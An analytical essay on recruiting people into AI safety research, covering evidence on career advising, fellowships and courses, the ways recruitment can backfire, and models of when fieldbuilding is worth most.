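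In 2018, the organisation 80,000 Hours counted people who said its work had led them to change their career plans and who expected to do more good as a result. Staff rated each change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on how likely it was to have happened anyway and how much more good the person would do. Ratings could also be negative. A move into a promising AI research post might rate 100, and starting a PhD with roughly a 10% chance of leading to such a post might rate 10.

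For the most valuable career changes, staff interviewed the person and often asked people in the field to estimate the value of the new career. They checked again at the end of each year, sometimes for several years, and lowered the rating if the person hadn't followed through. This method is more careful than counting job titles, but most of the total came from guesses about a small number of careers.

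80,000 Hours hasn't repeated these detailed case studies since 2020, as far as its published reviews show. It used a simpler test in its 2022 user survey, in which 1,021 people said it had increased their impact. Of these, 266 had taken a different job or degree course and estimated at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. Taken at face value, these estimates imply at least 80 changed careers. But the survey covered the website and podcast as well as advising, and the careers were spread over many problems besides AI.

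The 2025 review reports how many calls took place and how useful people found them, but not how many careers they changed. 80,000 Hours had considered not publishing a review, and warned that this one was more positive than a fuller version would have been. Its May 2026 advertisement, *Open position*, listed impact evaluation, including analyses of whether advising works, among the projects a new adviser might take on.

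The cost of advising is also hard to find, because the review gives only the whole organisation's cost, which was $10.38 million in 2024. In 2022 about 5.3 full-time staff worked on advising, so each of the 1,423 calls took roughly seven and a half hours of staff time. At the organisation's average cost per staff member that year, about $276,000, a call cost around $1,000.

That loss is small if the calls produce even a few researchers. Suppose each extra recruit adds three years of research at the advising staff's level, just as each recruit from Ines's course added three years at her level. The team would then have needed fewer than two extra recruits in 2022, or one for every 800 calls, to replace the research its members could have done.

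Of the people 80,000 Hours has advised, 76% say they changed their plans to something with more impact, but this doesn't show that the advice had a much larger effect. People usually ask for career advice when they are already thinking of changing career, and many would have changed their plans without a call.

The counterfactual effect is somewhat easier to see in headhunting, where 80,000 Hours suggests candidates to employers. It carried out 491 searches between 2023 and mid-2025 and learned of 24 placements they had helped bring about, or about one for every 20 searches. In 15 cases in 2025, the employer hadn't been considering the candidate, and the candidate hadn't applied by any other route. 80,000 Hours concluded that the jobs would probably have stayed empty, but employers might have hired other candidates. De Santis, who works there, put the total since 2025 at more than 40 placements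 by August 2026.

### Two trials of career advice

The best test of whether advice changes careers comes from Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work in animal advocacy. It ran two randomised trials around 2020 and 2021, one of advice calls and one of an online course. The calls lasted about an hour and resembled those of 80,000 Hours. The course took about nine weeks, covered animal advocacy and career strategy, and ended with help writing a career plan.

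In each trial, the charity invited a random half of the applicants to take part. It told the others it couldn't offer them the service, and surveyed both groups six months after they applied.

| | Advice calls | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Invited | 68 | 161 |
| Took part | 62 had a call | 120 completed at least a tenth, 42 all of it |
| Staff time to set up and run | 15 weeks | 10 weeks |

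People the charity had invited to a call reported more career-related action than those it had turned away. The share who had found a new role that they thought would help them do more for animals was about 10 percentage points higher, as was the share who had held several in-depth conversations about their plans. They also rated their own expected impact higher, by an average of about a quarter of a step on the scale, where one step is, for example, the difference between "no change" and "somewhat higher impact".

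The course's main effect was that about two in ten more people reported small changes to their long-term career plans. Neither service had much effect on attitudes, such as which causes people thought most important. The charity had predicted better results, but still found these impressive.

These apparent effects may not be real, though. Many people didn't answer the second survey, and more of them had been turned away than invited. Suppose a call has no effect, and 20 of the 100 people in each group change jobs. In the invited group, all 20 answer the survey along with 50 others, so 29% of respondents report a new job. In the group turned away, ten of the 20 have lost interest in the charity and don't reply. If the other ten reply along with 50 people who didn't change jobs, 17% of respondents report a new job. The call would seem to have raised the share by 12 percentage points.

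The research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. The samples were also small, with 68 people in one group and 66 in the other. Even with complete answers, the trial could have reliably detected only a large difference, such as a rise from 40% to 64%. It would probably have missed one extra person in ten finding a new role, though an effect of that size could be very valuable.

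The charity also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn, which avoids missing answers. It considered the results promising, but they covered at most 13 months after the application, which was too soon for many people to have carried out their plans.

The trials also could not show whether the calls or the course worked better, because the two services attracted different people. Applicants for calls tended to know more about effective altruism already. The charity guessed that a call did slightly more for each person but that the course was slightly more cost-effective, because each extra call took about two hours of staff time and each extra student took almost none. In its rough model, an expanded course came out ahead by about two to one, with very wide margins of error.

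The trials are weak evidence that 80,000 Hours' calls lead some people to act. They are even weaker evidence about research careers, because a new recruit to AI safety may need years of training, while some animal charity jobs are open to people with ordinary professional experience.

Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) later estimated that the course's results were comparable to adding five top candidates to the movement, each in an average job. It counted only people it knew had found paid jobs. From 2022 it based this estimate on interviews with participants who had found jobs, so it again relied on people's own views of what they would otherwise have done.

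### What happened to the participants

MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field that are still active. These are impressive results for a research fellowship, but MATS may not have caused all of them, because it chooses people who are very likely to do well and many of them had already decided to enter the field.

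MATS alumni describe smaller effects on their research. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports a 2024 survey of about 80 people, in which 10% said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% said by one to six months. It also reports that 8% said the programme had made their publication's quality "much higher". Someone could benefit in more than one way, so these percentages can't be added together to give a total effect.

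University groups publish much less. 80,000 Hours believes these groups can greatly increase the number of students who enter the field, and gives Harvard's AI Safety Student Team as an example, but offers no outcome figures. Groups can collapse when good organisers graduate, and their records may be lost. With members' consent, a group could keep its sign-up lists and, three years later, look up everyone's jobs in a few days.

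AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme in which small teams work on research projects, has a more useful estimate. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to assess its impact. Arb surveyed former participants, followed their careers, and estimated that 5–10% had become AI safety researchers who wouldn't otherwise have joined the field. It estimated the camp's cost at $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher. This implies that the camp spends only $1,200 to $1,500 per participant, so it can be good value even if at least nine in ten don't become researchers because of it.

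The value of a new researcher is still guesswork. If each one costs the camp $30,000 and does ten years of average research on adversarial robustness, the camp produces 333 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) per million dollars. The Center for AI Safety's 20% research discount rate reduces the ten years to about 4.5. With this discount, if half the recruits become research scientists and the others count for nothing, the result falls to about 75 QARYs per million dollars. A three-year delay before they start would reduce it further to 38, about a ninth of the first estimate.

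### Converting people and speeding them up

Arb counted only people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. Most of the other figures also include people who would have joined anyway but arrived sooner or better prepared.

Career advice can introduce people to a field or help those already committed to a problem pursue it, as two cases in 80,000 Hours' 2018 notes show. Carina Prunkl had a doctorate in the philosophy of quantum mechanics and planned to stay in the philosophy of physics. She learned about AI governance from 80,000 Hours' research, and an adviser pointed her to a programme in Oxford, where she became a researcher on the subject. Caleb W, a government policy adviser in New Zealand, was already committed to reducing risks to human survival when he applied. After advice on policy careers abroad, he began a master's degree at Georgetown University. He estimated a less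 than 50% chance that he would have been on that path without 80,000 Hours, but he would still have been aiming at the same problem from New Zealand.

A convert who stays six years adds far more research than someone who only starts six months early. If the early starter also leaves six months early, they add no extra time, but their research comes sooner. At a discount rate of 20% a year, that research is worth about 12% more.

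Costs per researcher can therefore be misleading. Suppose a fellowship spends $40,000 on each of 100 fellows, and 80 of them go on to work in the field. Its cost per researcher is $50,000. If only eight of the 80 would otherwise have stayed out of the field, it spent $500,000 for each researcher it added. But if the other 72 entered nine months earlier than they would have without the fellowship, they added 54 years of research, and the eight add 48 more if they stay six years each. The fellowship then paid about $39,000 for each extra year of research.

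Comparing the first of these figures with Arb's suggests that the fellowship is about two to four times as expensive as AI Safety Camp. Measured by cost per convert, it appears at least 17 times as expensive, but that measure omits more than half of what the fellowship added. Extra years of research are a fairer measure, though they don't account for the quality of the research.

The programmes work at different stages. Someone who discovers at the camp that they like research may go on to a fellowship, which spends a further $40,000 on them. Both programmes may count the same researcher, and the camp's cost doesn't include the later training. If the fellowship closed, the camp might produce fewer researchers even if the camp itself hadn't changed.

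Funders compare career advice programmes and fellowships to decide what to fund. Coefficient Giving assessed grants to such programmes in several countries by the number of high-impact career transitions per unit of cost. This comparison is fair only if "transition" means roughly the same thing in each programme. An advice service that sends committed students to fellowships would score well if it counted every student who later found a job.

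A programme can choose which effect to aim for. Animal Advocacy Careers thought calls would do most for people who were keen to help animals and had taken some steps but knew little about effective altruism, and for experienced professionals who could fill difficult vacancies. 80,000 Hours approaches talented people who could soon contribute to AI safety, and it may likewise find some who would switch fields and need little training. But some of the people it approaches are already doing useful work elsewhere and haven't asked for advice.

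### Advice that serves a cause

Donors pay for 80,000 Hours' advice because they expect the people it advises to do more good. Most applicants want that too, so an adviser can usually serve both donors and applicants. Their interests can still conflict, because a career change may be worth the risk for a cause but not for the person making it.

Leila, a hypothetical 42-year-old epidemiologist, runs a malaria programme well. An adviser thinks that AI policy is more important and that she has a 20% chance of getting a job in it. If she fails, she will lose two years and perhaps her present post. Suppose the adviser persuades fifty people like her to try. Ten get jobs in AI policy, and the adviser's organisation can report ten changed careers. The other forty have lost a total of eighty years, and fifty malaria programmes have had to find new managers.

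80,000 Hours' old rating system could record harm, because a change of plans could score below zero. But the count started with people who expected their new plans to do more good, so someone in Leila's position who had tried and failed might never report it.

The objection that advisers press experienced people to leave other good work dates back to at least 2023, when someone told 80,000 Hours' advisers of a rumour that they simply send everyone into AI safety. They replied that they certainly point people towards it more often than away from it, but had no good statistics. One adviser said she usually wouldn't strongly encourage someone to work on something else if they felt good about their current role, and would explore other options with someone burnt out by AI safety work. The advisers also argued that how well a job suits someone often matters more than the problem it addresses,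 and that people who learn machine learning can use it elsewhere if they don't find a safety job.

80,000 Hours has since defended fieldbuilding more generally, saying that it usually makes people think harder about their careers and that they tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them. This is a good answer for choices that clients can judge for themselves. Leila can tell whether she would enjoy policy work. However, she doesn't know how many people with her background have found such a job, and her adviser may know.

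The 2023 assurances also came before 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to concentrate on advanced AI. A year later, its advertisement for advisers described calls in which "the goal is often to change how someone thinks about a problem". That doesn't make the advice dishonest. If the adviser believes AI could cause a catastrophe and Leila wants to do as much good as she can, she would probably want to hear the argument. But she should know beforehand that the adviser wants to persuade her.

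Some effective altruists have complained that a casual visitor to the 80,000 Hours website could apply for an advising call without realising how strongly the organisation favoured work on AI. Others answered that its ranking of problems was public and that its advice could help people who never noticed the preference. 80,000 Hours now tells applicants on its advising page that the service is most useful to people open to the possibility of rapid AI progress, that it particularly wants to help people reduce risks from AI, and that donors pay for the service.

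An honest adviser would tell someone like Leila:

- who pays for the advice, and what result they hope to get for their money;
- which problems the organisation ranks first, and that well-informed people disagree with the ranking;
- how many people with similar experience tried to make the same move, how many found a job and how long it took them;
- what she could do if it failed, and whether she could return to her present field;
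- where she could get advice from someone with different priorities.

80,000 Hours publishes much of this, but its advising page doesn't give the success rate of people who tried to enter AI safety after a call. An adviser who doesn't know the odds can say so and suggest a smaller test. Leila, for example, could take an evening course and apply for three or four jobs before she resigns.

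## How recruitment can harm a field

In the multiplier formula, a recruit who does nothing useful counts as zero. Recruits who refuse to follow a change of priorities, or who finish their training and find no job, may count as close to zero. Some recruits count as negative, because they hasten the danger that the field exists to reduce or make outsiders distrust the field. Advocates can also do harm without recruiting anybody, by antagonising the scientists whose help they need.

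### Hostile neighbours

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser looked for lessons for AI safety in the early history of other fields. Two of these fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, had hardly grown in decades. Cryonics means freezing people whom medicine can't keep alive, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Companies had frozen only about 250 people since the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build tiny machines, called assemblers, that could make almost anything by bonding atoms together precisely.

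Advocates of both ideas wrote for a wide audience before they had done much technical work. Muehlhauser thinks this annoyed chemists and cryobiologists, who study life at low temperatures. These scientists saw unproven ideas getting more attention than their own results, and some wrongly suspected that the attention also brought in a lot of money. The advocates were also dismissive of the scientists. The scientists then kept the advocates out of professional life, and both fields lost their most natural recruits.

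Most of the details about cryonics come from Mike Darwin (1991), in *Cold War*, a history by a cryonicist who calls himself one of the "generals" in the conflict. He reports that a president of the Society for Cryobiology threatened to boycott the company that made storage vessels for frozen bodies, and that the company stopped supplying them. His source was an anonymous manager at the company. Written records exist for other events. In 1982 the society's members voted overwhelmingly for a rule that allowed it to exclude anyone who froze the dead in the hope of reviving them. In 1985 its board refused to publish two abstracts by cryonicists, although the research had nothing to do with cryonics. The society kept the rule until 2017.

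Darwin's history doesn't fit Muehlhauser's explanation very well. Robert Ettinger's popular book on cryonics, *The Prospect of Immortality*, came out in 1964, and some cryobiologists remained friendly for several years afterwards. Arthur Rowe, later one of the harshest critics, advised cryonicists by telephone in 1968 while they were freezing a patient. Another cryobiologist accepted research funding from them and wrote a column in their newsletter. Darwin claims that cryonicists answered their critics very mildly until the mid-1970s. By then, cryobiologists had already pressed colleagues to leave a cryonics advisory board. If Darwin is right, rudeness can't have started the quarrel, though a cryonicist would naturally remember his own side as polite.

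Darwin suggests several other causes. The early cryonics organisations looked amateurish, and the public confused them with cryobiologists. The organisations had too little money to make an alliance worthwhile, and they kept freezing people after scientists told them to stop. One cryobiologist blamed the 1982 rule on a slide show that Darwin gave to about 15 people at the society's meeting. The society's officers were apparently afraid of what would happen if the press found out.

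Eric Drexler published a technical paper on nanotechnology in 1981, five years before his popular book *Engines of Creation*, but his full technical treatment did not appear until 1992. Between 1986 and 1992, the idea received much more publicity than scrutiny. At the first conference of Drexler's Foresight Institute, in 1989, more than half of the talks covered subjects such as policy and the theory of computation, according to MIT Technology Review. When a magazine printed a technical critique by Garfinkel (1990), it remarked that the public debate had contained none until then.

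*Engines of Creation* also recruited Richard Smalley, the chemist who became Drexler's best-known opponent. Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, read the book in 1991 and said it had started his own work in nanotechnology. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters in which Smalley thanked Drexler for this, then argued that assemblers could not work. He wrote that precise chemistry needs something like an enzyme to guide the molecules, and that the enzymes we know of need water, in which nobody could make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler replied that a machine could control reactions without enzymes or water by holding molecules in the right positions.

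Smalley also told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. That same month, President Bush signed a law that gave nanotechnology research $3.7 billion, none of it reserved for Drexler's programme.

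Both fields may have stayed small because their central ideas didn't work or were too far off to be worth funding. A scientist at Rice University, where Smalley worked, said in *Support for Nanobots Shrinking* (2003) that nobody was working on Drexler's robots experimentally or had even the beginnings of a coherent plan. The New Atlantis (2004) countered that no critic had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. The technical obstacle is plainer in cryonics. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* explains that single cells often survive freezing, but a frozen and thawed kidney fails because ice destroys the connections between its cells.

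Muehlhauser acknowledges that doubts about feasibility might be the whole explanation, and says he is "very uncertain" whether the quarrels made much difference. His study also describes fields that prospered despite similar quarrels. When the US Senate considered a commission on medical ethics in 1968, the heart surgeon Christiaan Barnard called the idea an insult to doctors. Bioethics grew anyway, because the medical profession had neglected ethical questions and the government needed someone to answer them. The founders of law and economics, who applied economic reasoning to legal rules, told specialists in family law that nearly everything they believed was wrong. By the 1980s, these founders were entering the academic mainstream.

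The two cases therefore show that neighbouring scientists can hinder a small field, but they don't show that early publicity stunted either one. An advocate can still watch for signs of trouble, such as journals or societies rejecting work because of who did it, or established scientists helping only in private. Darwin mentions a leading organ researcher who wore his cryonics bracelet on his ankle so that colleagues wouldn't see it.

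AI safety is in a better position than either field was. Its papers regularly appear at the main AI conferences, as 80,000 Hours points out, so sceptical computer scientists can read them as well as popular books.

### Recruits who speed up AI

Between 2018 and 2020, one recruiter helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, find researchers through a series of workshops. The recruiter's most obvious success was a participant who seemed uninterested in AI safety at first but had decided to work on it by the end of their conversations. A few months later, this person left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities (making AI systems more powerful) at OpenAI, and was still doing that work years later.

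The recruiter still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm. But a short conversation can redirect someone's career, and a recruiter knows little about that person and has almost no control over what they do next. People who change their plans quickly may also be more confused than most about what would help. Someone who has just learned that AI may transform the world and has picked up some machine learning is also attractive to companies building AI.

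Ryan Kidd of MATS answered that, by his estimate, only about 2% of the fellowship's alumni worked on capabilities at leading AI companies. A further 22% worked on safety at for-profit companies, which alarmed the former recruiter much more than it did Kidd. Some critics think that such jobs mostly make the companies look responsible. Kidd conceded that AI safety researchers had not shunned OpenAI at the time of the workshops, and might later shun companies that MATS alumni join today.

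We can't judge from one recruiter's story how often this happens, and Kidd's 2% is his own estimate. The harm may also be smaller than it looks. If OpenAI would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, the recruit made little difference to its progress. Programmes could learn more by listing capabilities jobs separately when they report where alumni work, and by checking again after five years.

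### Warnings that attract builders

A populariser who warns that AI could destroy humanity has to persuade readers that AI could become extremely powerful. Some readers will conclude that they should build it, either for profit or because they think they would be more careful than others.

The best-known evidence is a February 2023 post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". According to the post, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

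Altman knows why he helped to start OpenAI, so his account is some evidence. But he was responding to a public critic who accused companies like his of endangering everyone, and he had a motive to say that the critic had helped to create them. The claim about DeepMind has independent support from DT Next, which reports that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010.

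Introducing DeepMind to an investor is different from warning the public, though. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, reports that Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten superhuman AI and only later came to fear it, so some of the people he inspired may have been responding to his early enthusiasm. Altman's post is therefore good evidence that Yudkowsky influenced the founders of AI companies, but weaker evidence that his warnings did. It can't show that he did more than anyone else, because DeepMind might have found another investor within months.

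It is also not clear that this influence was bad overall. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind have all said publicly that AI might cause human extinction, while the heads of most larger technology companies have played the risk down. If someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it may have been better that the founders had read the warnings. Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey suggests that Yudkowsky's writing also drew people into AI safety.

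Silence would also have harmed the field, since nobody can recruit researchers to a problem that nobody has heard of. But popularisers can spend more pages on what remains unsolved and fewer on how much money or power AI will bring. They can also check who writes to them. If most of the first hundred people who write to an author want to found AI companies, the book is attracting the wrong readers.

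### When newcomers outnumber their teachers

Newcomers learn a field's standards largely from people who already know them. If a field grows by 30% a year and nobody leaves, 23% of its members joined within the past year. If it doubles every year, half of them did. If growth is fast enough, newcomers learn mostly from each other, and mistakes that an experienced colleague would have caught start to spread.

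AI safety may be close to that point. If 3,000 people work in the field and all of the roughly 2,000 research fellows expected in 2026 stay, two in five members would be new. People already complain about standards, and not only among recent MATS participants. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* said that people use the names of promising approaches for something else to attract talent or investment, but offered no measurements.

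The meaning of "nanotechnology" changed greatly after Drexler introduced the word in the mid-1980s for work based on assemblers. By 2003 it covered so many other activities that he had renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing", as he explains in the letters that Baum introduced. When Congress funded nanotechnology, most of the money went to new materials made by variations on ordinary chemistry. This happened because established scientists were doing useful work at the same scale and the name suited it, not because of Drexler's own recruits.

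Newcomers can also improve a field. Theologians led much of early bioethics, until philosophers began to arrive in large numbers in the mid-1970s. Daniel Callahan, who co-founded one of the field's first institutes, recalled constantly struggling to get the philosophers even to tolerate theologians at meetings, because they found theological argument vague. The theologians must have felt that the field was losing what mattered most. Open Philanthropy's account suggests that the philosophers and lawyers gave bioethics a language that government commissions could use, and its influence grew.

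A change in a field's ideas is poor evidence of dilution. Newcomers who can't state the older view they have dropped are more worrying, as is a yearly rise in the number of people each experienced researcher has to supervise. The obvious remedy is to admit fewer people until some of the latest recruits can teach.

### One recruit's reputation

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of the best-known effective altruists and a large donor to AI safety. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Bergal cites his actions as an example of the "substantial negatives" in the record of groups working on catastrophic risks.

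Movements like to publicise their successful recruits, because a billionaire's support makes a cause look serious. If the billionaire turns out to be a fraud, outsiders may doubt the judgement of everyone who praised him. People who had never met Bankman-Fried had to answer for him, and groups that had counted on his money lost it. He had quickly become important to the field. In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, seven people named FTX's charitable foundation among their four main career influences, compared with six who named MATS.

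Bergal doesn't estimate how much trust AI safety lost. FTX also deceived professional investors, so a career adviser or student organiser could hardly have been expected to uncover the fraud. But advisers and organisers can avoid making one person the public face of a field. If a field gets much of its money from one donor, it is also a cause for concern if its members are reluctant to criticise that donor.

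### Rare harms and large ones

80,000 Hours and Bergal both think recruiting does more good than harm. 80,000 Hours says it has seen recruiters push people into worse work, put off capable newcomers and bring in people who alienated allies, but it says these outcomes are significantly rarer than good ones. It thinks people tend to notice unsuitable advice, and that few give up on AI safety after one bad impression, since even a mediocre introduction often makes them curious. However, it admits that people who never joined are hard to survey.

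Bergal's view rests on a personal best guess that groups concerned with catastrophic risks have had a very positive effect over the years, even after subtracting the damage done by people like Bankman-Fried. The essay doesn't set out the calculation. Bergal's optimism about future projects also applies mainly to those run by thoughtful people who know the field well.

80,000 Hours is a recruiter and Bergal's team funds recruiters, so both have a stake in whether recruitment harms the field, but they take the objection seriously. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people think AI safety has done more harm than good so far, for example by drawing attention to AI's economic potential or by linking safety to liberal politics. It accepts that anyone who thinks most current AI safety work is harmful has a valid reason not to recruit for it. Bergal suggests that sceptics judge each kind of programme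 separately, since some may do good even if others do harm.

Harms can be rare and still add up to more than the benefits, which is a problem for 80,000 Hours' argument. Suppose 3,000 people do AI safety research and must finish it before dangerous AI arrives. Anyone who brings its arrival forward by a week takes a week of research from each of them, or about 58 years in total.

Suppose a programme brings 100 people into AI who would otherwise have worked on something else. Ninety-five do three years of safety research each. Four take ordinary capabilities jobs for three years, alongside 10,000 other people. If progress is proportional to headcount, each of the four brings dangerous AI forward by less than three hours, which takes 0.9 years of research away from the safety field. The last recruit founds a company that brings dangerous AI forward by five weeks.

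| Recruits | What they do | Effect, in years of safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | Safety research | +285 |
| 4 | Ordinary capabilities jobs | −3.6 |
| 1 | Founds an AI company | −288 |
| 100 | All of them | −7 |

The programme does slightly more harm than good, even though useful recruits outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1. Almost all of the harm comes from the founder, and the four capabilities employees make little difference. The size of the founder's harm depends on how much sooner the company does the work than competitors would have. If it is only one week sooner, the programme adds about 224 years of research.

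All these numbers are invented, and research done just before the deadline could be worth more or less than average. But if harm is this unequal, we can't tell much from Kidd's 2% about whether MATS does more harm than good. A follow-up study should focus on the few alumni who start companies or control large sums of money, and ask people outside the programme what effect those alumni have had.

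## When in a field's life recruiting is worth most

A recruiter gives up research now in return for research later. Ines gave up two years of research and gained nine, but she would have gained only half as much if useful research had ended three years after her course. The value of recruiting also depends on whether a year of research does more good early or late in a field's life.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

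In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked which work on threats to human survival should come early and which should wait. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that AI wasn't the greatest danger, that regulation would have achieved more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Someone who starts ten years later can see the threat more clearly and wastes less effort.

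Other kinds of work are worth more if people do them early. One is course setting, Ord's term for deciding what a movement should work on. If a movement is training specialists when it needs generalists, it gets more of the wrong people each year until it changes course. Another is self-improvement, a lasting gain in ability such as a degree, which is more useful at 22 than at 60. A third is growth, which means using money or people to attract more of both. Ord thought that one early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

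Some research also needs an early start because its steps must be done in order. If a problem requires ten discoveries that each depend on the one before, doubling the staff in the last two years won't help much. Ord called this serial depth and was less sure of it than of his other reasons. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of two years at most.

Ord concluded that people should do more movement building, self-improvement and course setting over the following decade, and concentrate on specific risks after that. Nearsightedness is less of a problem for advocates, money and political influence, because a movement can redirect them when it learns more. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, earns academic respect or gives fundraisers something to cite.

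He also guessed that specific research in 2014 could plausibly have had less than a tenth of the value of later research, and that work on growth or course setting could plausibly have had ten times as much value. If both guesses are relative to later research, an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth a hundred hours of research that year.

Those guesses assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. Ord based this expectation on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Among respondents on a list of the top 100 AI researchers, the median was 2050.

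### Ord's argument with less time left

Many people now think human-level AI could arrive within ten years, and some expect it within two or three. Even on the old forecast, Ord's decade of movement building ended in 2024. By his reasoning, much of AI safety should have moved on to specialist research by now.

His hundredfold advantage is also much smaller over shorter periods. If it compounds at a steady rate over 25 years, it is only about 2.5-fold after five. That still favours recruiting, but it doesn't account for the time recruits need to learn the subject.

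Nearsightedness is also less of a problem now, because researchers can experiment on systems much like the ones they worry about. Ord was probably right about 2014, though. A student who trained in agent foundations then would find few colleagues now, even if the topic wasn't a waste of time. For a field whose problem is still decades away, Ord's original order of work still makes sense.

Recruiting is worth more when a field has more years of useful research ahead of it. Suppose an advocate gives up a year of research to recruit, that this brings in half a recruit on average, and that recruits are half as productive as the advocate. If useful research ends ten years after the advocate starts recruiting, a recruit has nine years to work, and the return is 0.5 × 0.5 × 9 = 2.25 years of research at the advocate's level. If it ends after four years, the return is only 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.75 years,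 and the advocate would have contributed more by staying in research.

Recruiting breaks even for the advocate at five years, or at six if recruits need a year of training. Nobody knows the horizon, so the advocate should average over the possibilities. If the horizon is either four years or ten, recruiting is the better choice whenever the chance of ten years is more than one in six. Someone who thinks AI will probably arrive in four years may therefore still have good reason to recruit.

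That threshold assumes a year of research is equally valuable in both cases. If AI arrives in four years, the field will have done less research by then, so each year may be worth more. If each is worth twice as much, the chance that AI takes ten years must be at least two in seven.

### A year of research today or six years later on

At the Center for AI Safety's research discount rate of 20% a year, research done today is worth about six times as much as the same research done eight years from now (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). Eight years is roughly how long a student halfway through a first degree would need to finish a PhD.

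The Center for AI Safety chose a rate of 20% because research topics often grow exponentially at first, so people who join early influence many who come later. It suggested that the study of neural networks' internal mechanisms might have 20% more researchers now if it had begun a year sooner. It also considered 30% plausible, and noted that the rate would be higher if advanced AI were closer.

Others think the most useful safety research needs more advanced models and better concepts than anyone has yet. If each year of waiting makes research 20% more valuable, a year of research today is worth only 0.23 years of research eight years from now.

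This disagreement can reverse the ranking of programmes for students and for professionals. For example, a workshop for professionals might produce ten years of research now, and a student programme twenty years of research in eight years' time. With the 20% discount, the student programme's research is worth 3.4 years today, far less than the workshop's ten. On the opposite view it is worth 86 years. Among the real programmes the Center for AI Safety assessed, undergraduate stipends came only slightly below the trojan contest, so even a somewhat lower discount rate would probably put the stipends ahead.

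The discount rate affects the advocate's decision just as much. This table shows the return on one year of advocacy, again assuming that the year produces half a recruit of half the advocate's quality.

| Years until useful research ends | Research loses 20% of its value a year | No change in value | Research gains 20% in value a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.61 |
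| 10 | 0.87 | 2.25 | 6.24 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 4.75 | 46.4 |

With the 20% discount, this advocate never quite breaks even. If research gains value at the same rate, the advocate breaks even within four years.

Ord's guess that later research was worth ten times as much implies a gain of about 10% a year over 25 years. He and the Center for AI Safety may both have been right when they wrote. In 2014 nobody knew what kind of system would be dangerous. By 2023 the Center could argue that advanced AI would probably grow out of large language models, so experiments on existing ones would still be relevant. The argument has held up well so far.

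### Whether to make a field better known or better liked

A young field can try to reach more people or to make a better impression on those it reaches. Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model for the Global Priorities Project scores each person on awareness, which is how much they know about a movement, and inclination, which is how favourably they see it or would see it if they knew more. People who score high on both become members, while those who know a lot about the movement and dislike it become opponents and may put others off.

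Sometimes the movement's final size is fixed, for example because nearly everyone will join once they understand it. Recruiters can then only change how soon it gets there, so raising awareness is the better strategy. Cotton-Barratt calculates the benefit as:

Benefit = (final size − current size) × time gained

In his example, a movement of 10,000 people is growing by ten a day and will eventually reach 100,000. Ten extra members bring its future growth forward by a day. That adds a day of work from 90,000 people, or about 250 years, so each new member is worth about 25 years of direct work. If the movement will only reach 20,000, each is worth about two and a half years, and if it will reach ten million, about 2,500 years.

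The calculation works only if members cause most of the growth. If newcomers arrive because of events in the news, one more member today hardly changes when the movement reaches its full size. Public interest in AI safety surged when capable language models appeared, so this seriously limits the calculation's use for that field.

If opinions affect the final size, inclination can matter far more. Suppose the movement of 10,000 is heading for a million, and a controversial stunt would bring in 300 people but permanently put off 1% of those who might join. The stunt would leave the movement 10,000 people smaller at full size, although it looks excellent at first because 1% of the present membership is only 100 people. Over the twenty years after growth stops, the movement would lose more than twice as much work as it gained from growing faster.

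Small changes in opinion can have large effects because few people are enthusiastic enough to join a movement. In a population of a billion with normally distributed attitudes, about 72,000 people are at least 3.8 standard deviations more favourable than average. If a movement that attracted only these people became just appealing enough to attract those at 3.7, it would gain another 35,000.

Cotton-Barratt advises movements to put inclination first when people take their opinions from those around them, or when the work will need political agreement. He would put awareness first when opinions are very hard to change, or when early work is much more valuable than late work, as it might be if there is a deadline. In the stunt example, a movement that reaches its deadline while still growing steeply gets the extra 3% of members and avoids most of the later loss. But if it needs governments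 to act before the deadline, the harm from the hostility could outweigh the benefit of the new members.

In some fields, doing research is the best way to recruit people. Cotton-Barratt thought this was true of existential risk in 2015. Charities that fight poverty could already point to methods that worked, but someone worried about human extinction could find little credible work to join or support. He therefore recommended research that clearly demonstrated ways to help, even if other projects would have had a larger direct effect in the short term.

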